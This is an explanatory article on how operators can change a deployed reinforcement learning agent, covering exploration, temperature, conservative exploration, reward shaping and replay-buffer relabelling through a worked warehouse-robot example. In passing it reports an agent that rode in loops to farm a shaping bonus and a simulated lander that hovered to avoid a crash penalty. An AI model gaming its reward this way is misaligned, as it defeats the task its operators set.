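# Changing the behaviour of a deployed reinforcement learning agent without retraining it from scratch

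## What can be changed in a deployed agent, and what does a change cost?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and the next state. It must learn by trial and error which actions lead to a lot of reward, including reward that arrives much later, because nobody tells it the correct action. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play Go, steer stratospheric balloons, match drivers with passengers and train language models. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

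An agent counts as deployed once its actions affect real users, machines or customers. Its operator may later find a fault in it or want it to behave differently. The operator can train a new agent from scratch, but this is usually slow. The alternative is an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the existing agent, its reward or its actions.

A few terms recur in all of them. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an open textbook, writes as

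G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards; with γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes. An action value, or Q-value, is the agent's estimate of the return it will get by taking a particular action now and following its policy afterwards. Some agents compare action values and choose the action with the highest one. Others have a network that outputs a probability for each action directly.

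An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best may never find out that another is better. Exploration means trying other actions to learn about them, and the simplest method is to pick an action at random with some small probability. This does little harm in a simulator, but Bista points out that a real drone cannot crash thousands of times to learn. An agent also shouldn't overload a working communications network to find out what happens.

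Many agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past states, actions and rewards that they can learn from again without repeating the actions. Engineers usually save copies of the weights during training. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and returning to one is called a rollback.

### A delivery robot

Take a warehouse robot that gets +10 for a delivery and −1 for every step, without discounting. It has two routes. The one through the aisle takes 4 steps, so it is worth 10 − 4 = 6. The outer route takes 6 steps and is worth 4. To keep the arithmetic small, treat the route as a single choice, which leaves the robot with just two action values to learn. After each trip it moves the value of the route it took a tenth of the way towards the return it received:

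new value = old value + 0.1 × (return − old value)

The 0.1 is the learning rate. If the aisle's value starts at zero, the first trip raises it to 0.6 and the second to 1.14. After 22 trips it is about 5.4, nine-tenths of the way to 6. By the time the robot goes into service, the two values have settled at 6 and 4, so the robot takes the aisle.

People then start working in the aisle, and the operator wants the robot to go round the outside. The robot still works as designed, but its reward counts steps and deliveries and has no term for people, so it still favours the aisle by 2 points. More experience won't change this. As long as each route earns the same reward as before, another thousand trips will leave the values at 6 for the aisle and 4 for the outside.

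The position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists changed goals like this one among four ways a deployed agent's circumstances can come to differ from those it was trained for. The agent's own actions can also alter its surroundings, outside conditions can shift (seasons, worn hardware, new regulations), and situations can arise that training never covered. In those three cases the agent's reward may at least show that something is wrong, but when the goal changes, somebody has to intervene.

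### Frozen agents and learning agents

The effect of an intervention depends heavily on whether the agent is still learning. A frozen agent is a deployed agent whose weights no longer change. A learning agent keeps updating its weights or action values from new experience.

Most well-known reinforcement learning agents were trained extensively before deployment and then held fixed, a pattern Behdin and colleagues call "train-then-fix". Their examples include AlphaGo, the Dota 2 player OpenAI Five, and the controllers that flew balloons and shaped the plasma in tokamak fusion reactors. Their examples of agents that keep learning after deployment are commercial. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that assigns drivers to riders and keeps updating its value estimates from the results. The developers of Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests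 a day, release a model, collect users' responses to its suggestions, and update the model in a repeating cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor's cycle also shows that the distinction between the two terms is not sharp. Each version of the model is fixed between releases, so there is at least a moment when the company could hold one back. An operator planning an intervention needs to know whether the agent will keep changing afterwards without anyone deciding on each change.

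Behdin and colleagues think agents should keep learning after deployment wherever a trustworthy reward is available. They cite Cursor Tab, which showed 21% fewer suggestions while users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, and Lyft, which gained over $30 million a year in revenue. The opposing view is that a fixed policy is safer, because engineers can test it exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that conditions change anyway, so a fixed policy either gets worse or needs human repair, and both carry risks. That seems right, but the two cases are commercial successes picked to make the point, and acceptance rates and revenue are weak evidence of safety. Lyft's own team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive trials that switched back and forth between policies in live service before the global launch.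 In the warehouse, continued learning would only reinforce the agent's preference for the aisle, because the reward itself is out of date.

*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that cannot be retrained when their goal changes after training and approval. The data may be off limits, retraining may cost too much, or any change to the policy may require a new round of validation.

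### Where an operator can act

*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) groups the ways to influence a reinforcement learning agent from outside by what they change: the reward, the agent's internal settings (learning rate, discount factor, exploration rate), its policy or choice of action, or the environment around it. A barrier across the aisle would change the environment and solve the robot's problem without changing the robot, but Bignold and colleagues note that changing the environment is often impossible outside a simulator.

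An operator with a large trained network in service can change the agent's behaviour in several ways. A reset replaces some or all of the network's weights with fresh random ones. The operator can also alter the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from state to action. An override is cruder and replaces the agent's chosen action with another before the agent acts. The same intervention can have quite different effects on different kinds of agent.

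| Where the operator acts | Frozen agent | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration setting | Actions become more or less random; the agent learns nothing from them | The agent also gathers different experience to learn from |
| Reward | No effect until someone resumes training | Behaviour can shift as updates absorb the new reward |
| Weights, by further training (fine-tuning) | Engineers train a copy, then swap it in | The extra training mixes with updates already under way |
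| Weights, by reset | Skill disappears and nothing rebuilds it | The agent relearns from its replay buffer and new experience |
| Saved version, by rollback | The earlier behaviour returns and stays | The earlier behaviour returns, but the agent may learn the fault again |
| Activations | Behaviour changes for as long as the alteration is in place | Later weight updates may partly cancel the alteration |
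| Executed actions, by override | The outcome changes; the agent's next choice does not | The override also becomes experience, with effects on later choices |

The reward row is the one operators are most likely to misunderstand. Reward affects behaviour only through learning, so if an operator completely rewrote the reward of a delivery robot with a frozen policy, the robot would still drive down the aisle.

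### How far a change moves the policy

Behaviour can change a little or a lot, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same actions. For a new policy p and an old policy q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

where the sum runs over all the actions a. Suppose the robot explores a little, so that it takes the aisle on 90% of trips and the outer route on 10%. A mild intervention shifts this to 80% and 20%. The divergence is then

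0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.094 + 0.139 ≈ 0.04

Identical policies score zero. An even split between the routes scores 0.51. Swapping the two probabilities, so that the robot goes round the outside 90% of the time, scores 1.76.

The measure isn't symmetrical, so going from the even split back to the old policy scores 0.37, not 0.51. If the old policy never took the outer route, the formula divides by zero, and every new policy that sometimes takes that route is infinitely far from the old one.

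Hossain and colleagues use the divergence to track how far an adjusted policy strays from the approved one, averaging it over the states the agent visits. This is sensible because evidence about the old policy becomes less informative about the new one as the two move apart. But the divergence doesn't measure danger. If the robot went from taking the aisle 90% of the time to taking it 100% of the time, more people would meet the robot, yet the divergence would be only about 0.11, a sixteenth of the divergence for the change the operator wants.

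### What a change costs

A single cost figure for each intervention hides who bears the cost and when. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which deals with deployed models whose data drifts over time, assigns a cost of 5 units to retraining, 1 to recalibration and 0 to doing nothing. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to reflect the burden of computing, validation and governance. The ranking of interventions also depends on which kind of cost matters most, so it helps to consider seven kinds separately.

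**Computation** is the easiest requirement to measure. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives figures for Olmo 3, an open language model. After releasing it, the developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors, roughly 113,000 processor-hours, to produce the next version. Working out how to train such a model can take 10 to 100 times as much computation as the last few runs.

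**New experience** means the trips, rides or conversations an agent needs before a change takes effect. An accurate simulator can supply it quickly, but physical machines are slower. Behdin and colleagues cite a robot-grasping method that cut the requirement from 580,000 real-world samples to 5,000, which is still a lot to collect on a physical robot.

**Human labour** covers the work of engineers, data labellers and supervisors. Lambert estimates that a human judgement of which of two answers is better costs about a dollar or more, while an AI model's judgement costs less than a cent. Live supervision is worse in one respect, because somebody has to watch the agent the whole time to know when to give advice, as Bignold and colleagues observe.

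**Performance lost during the change** is different from **harm risked during the change**. Under the robot's present reward, each trial of the outer route loses 2 points, while each trip through the aisle loses none but may injure somebody. Later deliveries can make up for the lost points but not for an injury.

**Re-checking** is the work of finding out what else the change did. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, observe that an agent can keep running after a change while having lost abilities its job requires. They want acceptance criteria fixed before anyone starts adjusting, and fresh evidence that the altered agent meets them. Chance variation makes this laborious. In a comparison they cite, of seven language models each run in three coding set-ups, the median rate at which hard tasks flipped between pass and fail was 13% both when the researchers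 swapped the set-up and when they reran the tasks with nothing changed. A single before-and-after test would therefore give an operator little information about a change's effects. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) describes theoretical work, going back at least to 2019, that starts from the burden of switching policies and studies algorithms that learn well while changing the deployed policy as few times as possible.

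Finally, changes differ in how **difficult they are to undo**. An operator can switch off an override or an alteration to the activations immediately. Undoing fine-tuning requires a checkpoint saved beforehand, which fully restores the old policy if the agent is frozen. If the agent is still learning, restoring the old weights may not be enough, because the replay buffer has since filled with newer experience. The environment may also have changed. For example, a recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like, and loading a checkpoint does not restore their earlier tastes.

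## What does making the agent explore more or less achieve?

Exploration is often the easiest thing to change in a deployed agent, because a single number controls it. Under the simplest rule, epsilon-greedy choice, the agent picks at random from all the actions with probability ε, and otherwise takes the one with the highest action value. The delivery robot rates the aisle at 6 and the outer route at 4. With ε = 0.1, it picks at random on a tenth of its trips. Half of those picks are the aisle, so it takes the outer route on 5% of trips. Each outer trip loses 2 points, an average loss of 0.1 points over all trips.

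Epsilon-greedy choice takes no account of how bad the alternatives are. Softmax choice does, because it gives each action a probability that rises with its value:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T)

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, the sum runs over all actions b, and T is the temperature. The agent almost always takes the highest-valued action when T is near zero, and chooses almost evenly among all actions when T is very high. The robot takes the aisle on 88% of trips at temperature 1 and on 55% at temperature 10.

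Agents whose network outputs probabilities directly often get their exploration from an entropy bonus, which training adds to the reward. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

It is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and 0.69 for an even split between two actions. Training with the bonus looks for the policy that maximises

Σ p(a)Q(a) + T × H

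and the answer is the softmax formula, as Wang and Vinel (2020), in *Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network*, explain. At temperature 1, always taking the aisle scores 6 and an even split scores 5.69. Taking the aisle 88% of the time scores 5.76 + 0.37 = 6.13, and no other split does better.

An operator who wants the robot out of the aisle can't achieve this by changing how much it explores. Both rules favour the action with the higher value, so the robot takes the aisle at least half the time, however much randomness the operator adds. With exploration turned off, it takes the aisle every time. To make the robot prefer the outer route, the operator has to change the values themselves, for example through a reward penalty for the aisle.

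### What a learning agent can discover

Suppose a new door shortens the outer route to 2 steps and raises its value to 8. A frozen robot with ε = 0.1 earns the extra points on 5% of its trips but doesn't change its behaviour. A learning robot that never explores doesn't improve either, because it never takes the outer route and its estimate for that route stays at 4.

If the robot both learns and explores, each outer trip moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 8, and the estimate passes 6 after the seventh outer trip. With ε = 0.1, seven outer trips take about 140 trips in total. With softmax choice at temperature 1, they take only about 30, because the robot picks the outer route more often as its estimated value rises. Once the estimate has passed 6, the robot prefers the outer route even if the operator turns exploration off.

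Wang and Vinel's own 2020 experiment was a harder version of this. They trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, but with ε at 0.01 it soon learned to hover above the ground indefinitely. The agent lost 100 points for crashing, and each episode stopped after 1,000 steps, so by hovering it avoided the penalty but also missed the reward for landing. Starting with a lot of exploration and gradually reducing it didn't help. The researchers then added a counter that rose by one whenever an episode ran out of time and halved whenever one didn't. When the counter reached ten, they set ε back to 1. Over 10,000 episodes the average reward climbed to about 200, which means a smooth landing in the right place. The agent never reached that level without the resets.

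The published curves show individual training runs in a simulator, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The method also needed a person to notice the hovering and write a test for it.

### Exploring on a budget

An operator may be willing to lose some reward to exploration but want a limit on the loss. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, set the limit relative to the old policy. At every moment t,

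expected reward collected up to t ≥ (1 − α) × expected reward of the old policy up to t

where α is the fraction the operator is prepared to give up. For the robot, take the aisle as the old policy and set α to 0.1. It must then average at least 5.4 per trip. Every aisle trip earns 6 and adds 0.6 to a surplus. An outer trip earns 4 and uses up 1.4, so the robot can afford one after three aisle trips. For an untried route that might earn nothing at all, it would have to save up over nine.

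The constraint is harder to meet when actions change the agent's state. A step that is harmless in itself may lead to a state from which no policy can meet the constraint. Returning to the old policy may not rebuild the surplus immediately, because the agent is now in a state the old policy would not have reached. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps a set of models of the environment that fit the data so far. It finds the policy that looks best under the most favourable model, then uses pessimistic estimates to check whether running that policy could break the constraint. If it could, the agent runs the old policy instead.

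In a simulated stock-control problem, the old policy earned 0.565 per step and the best possible policy earned 0.603. Across 100 runs, the conservative agent always met the constraint, while an unconstrained version often broke it during the first 15,000 steps. The conservative agent learned more slowly because it had to follow the old policy at first, and for longer when α was small.

The guarantee holds with high probability, for expected reward, in problems with a limited number of states and actions. The basic version also requires knowing how well the old policy performs, which is reasonable for a policy that has been in use for a long time. For physical machines, the most important assumption is that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. A robot that has fallen down a stairwell can't do this, so the theory doesn't cover the accidents an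 operator would most want to prevent.

A running total also permits one terrible trip after many good ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require the expected return to stay above a floor in every episode, for example to keep a robot from damaging itself while it learns to walk. A surplus from earlier episodes can't make up for a later shortfall. Their algorithm mixes the old policy with an exploratory one and adjusts the proportions. With a floor of 5.4, the delivery robot could take the outer route with a probability of up to 30%, or an untried route that might earn nothing with a probability of up to 10%.

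This rule is stricter, but it still constrains only the expected return, so an individual episode can go badly. It also requires an old policy that is already safe, or enough data to reconstruct one. Both methods protect only what the reward measures. If the reward doesn't penalise driving through the aisle, the warehouse robot can do so on every trip and still satisfy either constraint.

### Live tests on video recommenders

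By 2024 two large companies had published measurements of the benefits and drawbacks of exploration with real users. A recommender chooses which video to show and learns from the response. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-week experiment on Facebook Watch in which about 6% of the videos shown to some users were exploratory, meaning they came from creators new to those users. The system chose among these creators by Thompson sampling, which draws a random estimate of each creator's appeal from the range that fits the data so far and picks the creator with the highest estimate. Creators with little data have a wide range, so they sometimes get the highest estimate.

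The researchers split users into four groups by whether they saw exploratory videos and whether their recommendations came from a model trained on exploration data. The models trained with and without exploration data had equally large training sets.

| Users see exploratory videos | Model trains on exploration data | Engagement, relative to neither |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% |
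| Yes | Yes | No significant change |

Showing people less certain choices caused the immediate 0.53% drop. The data this produced later led to the 0.28% gain, among users who had not experienced that drop. Users who had both the less certain choices and the benefit of the data also formed 3.5% more "strong creator connections", meaning repeated engagement with the same creator, although Meta keeps the exact threshold secret.

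The group that saw exploratory videos from a model that learned nothing from them was in a similar position to users of a frozen agent with exploration switched on. These users experienced the full downside of exploration, but they still formed 0.55% more strong connections, presumably because some of them liked what they found. So exploration by a frozen system can benefit its users even though the system doesn't improve.

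Four weeks is short, and comparing groups of users misses part of the benefit, because when exploration finds a good new video, the ordinary recommender soon shows it to the comparison group too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem on a Google short-video platform by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored 5% of the videos and saw no others. One side reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost access to those slots and had to compete normally. On the exploring side, 119% more videos then collected 100 further positive responses within a week than on the other side, and about 50% more reached 10 million within three months.

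To find out whether users care, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in line with the loss of discoverable videos, and the drop grew over time. They infer that adding discoverable videos would raise satisfaction, which is plausible, though they concede that the benefit may level off as the stock grows. A separate six-week test supports them more directly. Its ranking system added random variation to each video's score, more where the model was less certain, and the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily compared with the normal system. At both companies, the recommender kept learning throughout.

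### Temperature in language models

A language model chooses its next token, a short piece of text, using the same softmax formula, with the network's raw scores in place of action values. Its weights normally stay fixed while it answers, so changing the temperature only changes how random its choices are. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models on 1,094 factual questions at temperatures 0 and 1. The share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point.

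Too much randomness can wreck the output, though. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, within the usual range of defaults (0.6 to 1.0), and at 1.3, above it. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on a multiple-choice exam, and the others lost at most 10. The six lost points because their text ran on until it hit the length limit or stopped without an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Discarding the least likely tokens before each draw recovered nearly all of the loss, but gave no gain in models whose scores had held up. Each task had only 50 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but the gap between the two groups is wide.

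Too little randomness causes a different failure, in which the model gets stuck repeating itself. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition maths problems to open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. At temperature 0, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model it had learned from.

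Pipis and colleagues explain the gap by what the small model failed to learn. Suppose the large model takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. If the small model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each step 14%. Restating the fact, still at 30%, is now its most likely choice, so at temperature 0 it does that every time. A higher temperature lets it stop repeating itself, but the useful step still has a low probability, so its answers are still longer than necessary. For this reason, they call temperature a "stopgap".

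The same limit appears in models damaged by compression. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased a mildly damaged model's accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%, but a badly damaged model stayed at 16–17%.

Randomness helps a frozen model most when it gets several attempts and something can check them, as unit tests check code. If one attempt succeeds with probability P, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)ᴷ. At P = 20%, ten attempts give 89%. At temperature 0, all ten would be the same. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the success rate on each question varies with temperature and almost always found a single peak. For some questions the peak is at zero, because the model's most likely answer is right and randomness can only make it worse. For the rest, the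 most likely answer is wrong and some positive temperature is best. Mixing temperatures across attempts beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K, but a single temperature chosen to suit K achieved most of that gain.

When a model is still in training, temperature also affects which attempts it learns from. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems at three temperatures. Its average score across six maths tests was 37.6% after training at 0.6, 38.5% at 1.0 and 39.6% at 1.2. A version that learned to set its own temperature for each token averaged 40.9%. These differences are modest and come from one family of models.

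More exploration doesn't guarantee variety. In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) built a toy task with four equally good solutions. An epsilon-greedy learner settled on one of them, while an agent that chose actions by applying a softmax to the action values of a purely random policy covered all four.

Many operators can no longer change the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models don't support the setting and DeepSeek's ignores it. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists it as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping. The software developer Schmalbach reports on his blog that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting. If a model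 ignores it without returning an error, an operator who lowers the temperature can wrongly conclude that the model has become more predictable.

### Random actions near hazards

If the warehouse had a third route, valued at −20, over a loading ramp where the robot usually tips over, an epsilon-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 would take it about once in 30 trips. With softmax choice, the robot would take the ramp about once in 200 billion trips at temperature 1, but about once in 25 at temperature 10, which is worse than epsilon-greedy. Softmax choice also protects the robot only from dangers that its action values already reflect. If the robot has never tried the ramp, its estimate of the ramp's value may be far too high.

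Most agents make many choices per episode, so even a small ε can produce several random ones. With ε = 0.01, the simulated lander made about ten random choices in a full episode of 1,000 steps. A wrong thrust does little harm high above the ground but may cause a crash just before landing. An operator who knows which states are dangerous can switch exploration off in only those states.

In language models, the main danger of randomness is inconsistent responses to harmful requests, more than increased compliance with them. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, the models treated between 5% and 12% of requests differently from one run to the next, for example by refusing once and then partially answering. Hardware rounding and errors by the model that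 graded the answers explain at least part of this variation. At temperature 1.0, the range rose to 12% to 24%. Full compliance was lowest at 1.0, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. For one of the models, a single run agreed with the verdict from repeated runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0, so an operator who raises the temperature also needs to test more.

The change is easy to reverse. On a frozen agent, setting ε or T back to its old value fully restores the old behaviour without a checkpoint. An agent that is still learning keeps what it learned in the meantime, which may be little if the period was short. When Wang and Vinel reset ε to 1, the lander's reward fell steeply, but its action values barely changed, and it could have flown as well as before by going back to the actions it rated highest. After a long period of exploration, the values will have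 changed, and an operator will need a checkpoint to restore them.

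## What does changing the reward do to an agent that is already trained?

An operator who wants the delivery robot to prefer the outer route can change its reward, but engineers use "reward shaping" for two different operations. Potential-based shaping adds a reward of a special form, which can speed up learning but does not change which policy is best. The other operation, such as adding a penalty for entering the aisle, can make a different policy best.

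In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) uses "shaping" only for an extra reward that the agent trains on while engineers still judge it by the original reward. In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Carmel and Katz (2023) use "reward reshaping" for penalties on bad actions. These penalties come with no guarantee about the best policy.

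A bonus that looks helpful can stop an agent from doing its task. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) recounts a 1998 example in which Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent extra reward while it was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Instead of going to the goal, the agent rode in a loop and collected the bonus repeatedly.

### Why potential-based shaping can't change the best policy

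A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The operator assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Entering a state with a high potential therefore adds to the reward, and leaving it subtracts from it. Suppose the operator gives the midpoint of the robot's outer route a potential of 5 and every other place a potential of 0. Without discounting, the robot gains 5 points when it reaches the midpoint and loses them on the next step. The outer route is still worth 4 and the aisle 6, so the gap between them is still 2.

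The proof adds up the extra rewards over a run of N steps, through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last, so the sum collapses like a folding telescope to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

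If the task never ends, and γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as N grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every action value in a state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the same action still has the highest value. If the robot's starting point has a potential of 3, its two action values there fall from 6 and 4 to 3 and 1, still 2 apart. Softmax action probabilities don't change either, because they depend only on the differences between values.

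Ng and colleagues also proved that no other extra reward attached to individual moves is guaranteed to preserve the best policies when nothing is known about the environment. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any non-trivial environment still has some bonuses outside the potential-based family that preserve them. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also preserves the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues such transformations. But preserving the best policy doesn't always preserve behaviour. Doubling the robot's reward makes the routes worth 12 and 8, and a softmax robot at temperature 1 would then take the aisle on 98% of trips instead of 88%.

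So potential-based shaping can't get the robot out of the aisle. It can only help an agent learn faster, for instance when it has to relearn after some other change. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state. The best action would then immediately score zero and every other action less than zero, so the agent wouldn't have to wait for the delivery to find out which was better. Nobody has those values in advance, but a deployed agent has estimates of them for its old task, which could be a useful starting point if the new task is similar.

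How much time shaping saves is less clear. Bahrpeyma notes that the theory mostly concerns safety, and that the few results on speed each apply to a particular construction. Bahrpeyma also cites 2025 experiments in which Müller and Kudenko added a constant to the potential of agents with neural networks. In theory the constant doesn't change what the agent should do, but it measurably changed how well the shaping worked.

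### Tasks that end and potentials that change

In a task that ends, such as a delivery that is over when the robot drops off its load, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. Its value depends on the final state, and therefore on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The agent receives no reward for reaching the first, which has a potential of 1,000, and a reward of 100 for reaching the second, which has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of zero in the state before them, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent learns to prefer the final state with no original reward.

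Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, including the state an agent is in when it runs out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Cancelling the bonus on the last step doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end may also have unequal potentials. Bahrpeyma adds that when an agent learns its potential from data, engineers have to set the final potential to zero explicitly, since learning won't necessarily do so.

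Potentials can also change while the agent learns. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case, with the extra reward

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential at step k. Each state's potential on arrival must be the one the agent pays back on departure, so that the terms still cancel. Bahrpeyma's review sets out several further conditions. The environment and the original reward must stay the same, the potentials must be bounded or end at zero, and each potential may use only information available at the time. If the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger problem that includes the agent's internal state, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

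A replay buffer makes it easy for the arrival bonus and departure charge to stop matching. Suppose the operator raises the midpoint's potential from 2 to 5, and the software recomputes the arrival bonus in stored trips but leaves the departure charge as recorded. Each stored outer trip now gains 5 and loses 2, a net gain of 3. This makes the route appear to be worth 7, more than the aisle, although the operator only wanted to speed up learning. Recomputing both terms with the new potential makes them cancel again. Bahrpeyma warns that even then, every later revision gives the agent a slightly different problem, and the theorem doesn't cover how well a neural network adapts to that.

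One published method learns a potential from arbitrary advice, and its developers claimed that it preserved the best policy as long as the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in the proof and showed that bad advice could leave the agent with a worse policy. They corrected the method, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. Their own alternative pushes the agent towards the advice at first and gradually reduces the push to zero.

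Forbes and colleagues tried this and two other policy-preserving methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with extremely rare rewards. None of the three beat an ordinary bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the policy, but their new method did. It adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look better or a better one look worse. In practice, it uses the agent's own value estimates to detect these cases, so bad estimates can lead to bad corrections.

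### From a new reward to new behaviour

Changing the reward has no effect on a frozen agent until someone trains it again. Suppose instead that the robot is still learning, and the operator subtracts 3 points from the reward for every trip through the aisle. The aisle's true value falls from 6 to 3, below the outer route's 4, so the outer route is now best. With a penalty of less than 2, the aisle would still be the best route, however long the robot trained.

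The robot's estimate for the aisle is still 6, though, and it changes only when the robot goes there. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate after n more aisle trips is

3 + 3 × 0.9ⁿ

This value is 4.05 after ten trips and 3.94 after eleven. A greedy robot, which always takes the route it rates highest, therefore drives through the aisle 11 more times before it switches. The operator introduced the penalty to protect the people in the aisle, but they have to put up with those trips first.

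A larger penalty makes the robot switch routes sooner, after three trips with a penalty of 10 points and after one with 30. But the size of the penalty also affects what the robot does when its options change. Suppose the outer route is blocked and the robot can stay at its base for 0 points. With a penalty of 3, the aisle is still worth 3 points, so the robot uses it. With a penalty of 10, the aisle is worth −4, so the robot stays at its base and delivers nothing. The operator has to decide which behaviour is right before raising the penalty to speed up the switch.

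An agent with a replay buffer can take much longer. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 aisle trips, each stored with a return of 6, and the robot learns from random samples of them. Each new trip has a return of 3 and replaces the oldest one. The estimate tends towards the average of the stored returns, which falls below 4 only once more than two-thirds of the trips carry the new reward. That takes about 667 trips instead of 11.

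The remedy is to subtract 3 from the stored reward for every aisle trip in the buffer. Eleven replayed updates then have the same effect as eleven real trips, without the robot encountering anyone in the aisle. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses an algorithm that can learn from old data for a related reason, because human corrections are expensive to collect.

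Relabelling works only if the records contain whatever the new reward depends on. If the operator wants to penalise aisle trips only when people are present, but the robot never logged whether anyone was there, the operator can't calculate the new rewards. The stored trips also have to describe the warehouse as it is now. Without recent trips by the outer route, the agent can learn that the aisle has become worse, but not whether the outer route is any good. Some algorithms learn only from actions chosen by the current policy, so old records are of little use to them.

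Removing the penalty may not restore the old behaviour. After 11 trips, the greedy robot's estimate for the aisle is 3.94 and it has stopped going there, so the estimate stays at 3.94 even if the operator removes the penalty. One random trip through the aisle would then raise the estimate to 4.15, and the robot would start using the aisle again. Otherwise, the operator needs to relabel the stored trips or restore an earlier version of the agent.

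Even potential-based shaping can temporarily disrupt a trained agent's behaviour when an operator switches it on. With a potential of 3 at the start, the true values of the aisle and the outer route become 3 and 1, but the stored estimates are still 6 and 4. The greedy robot again lowers only the aisle's estimate, and after 11 trips it tries the outer route. It makes four outer trips in all before settling back in the aisle. The theorem still holds because it concerns the best policy, not what the agent does while learning.

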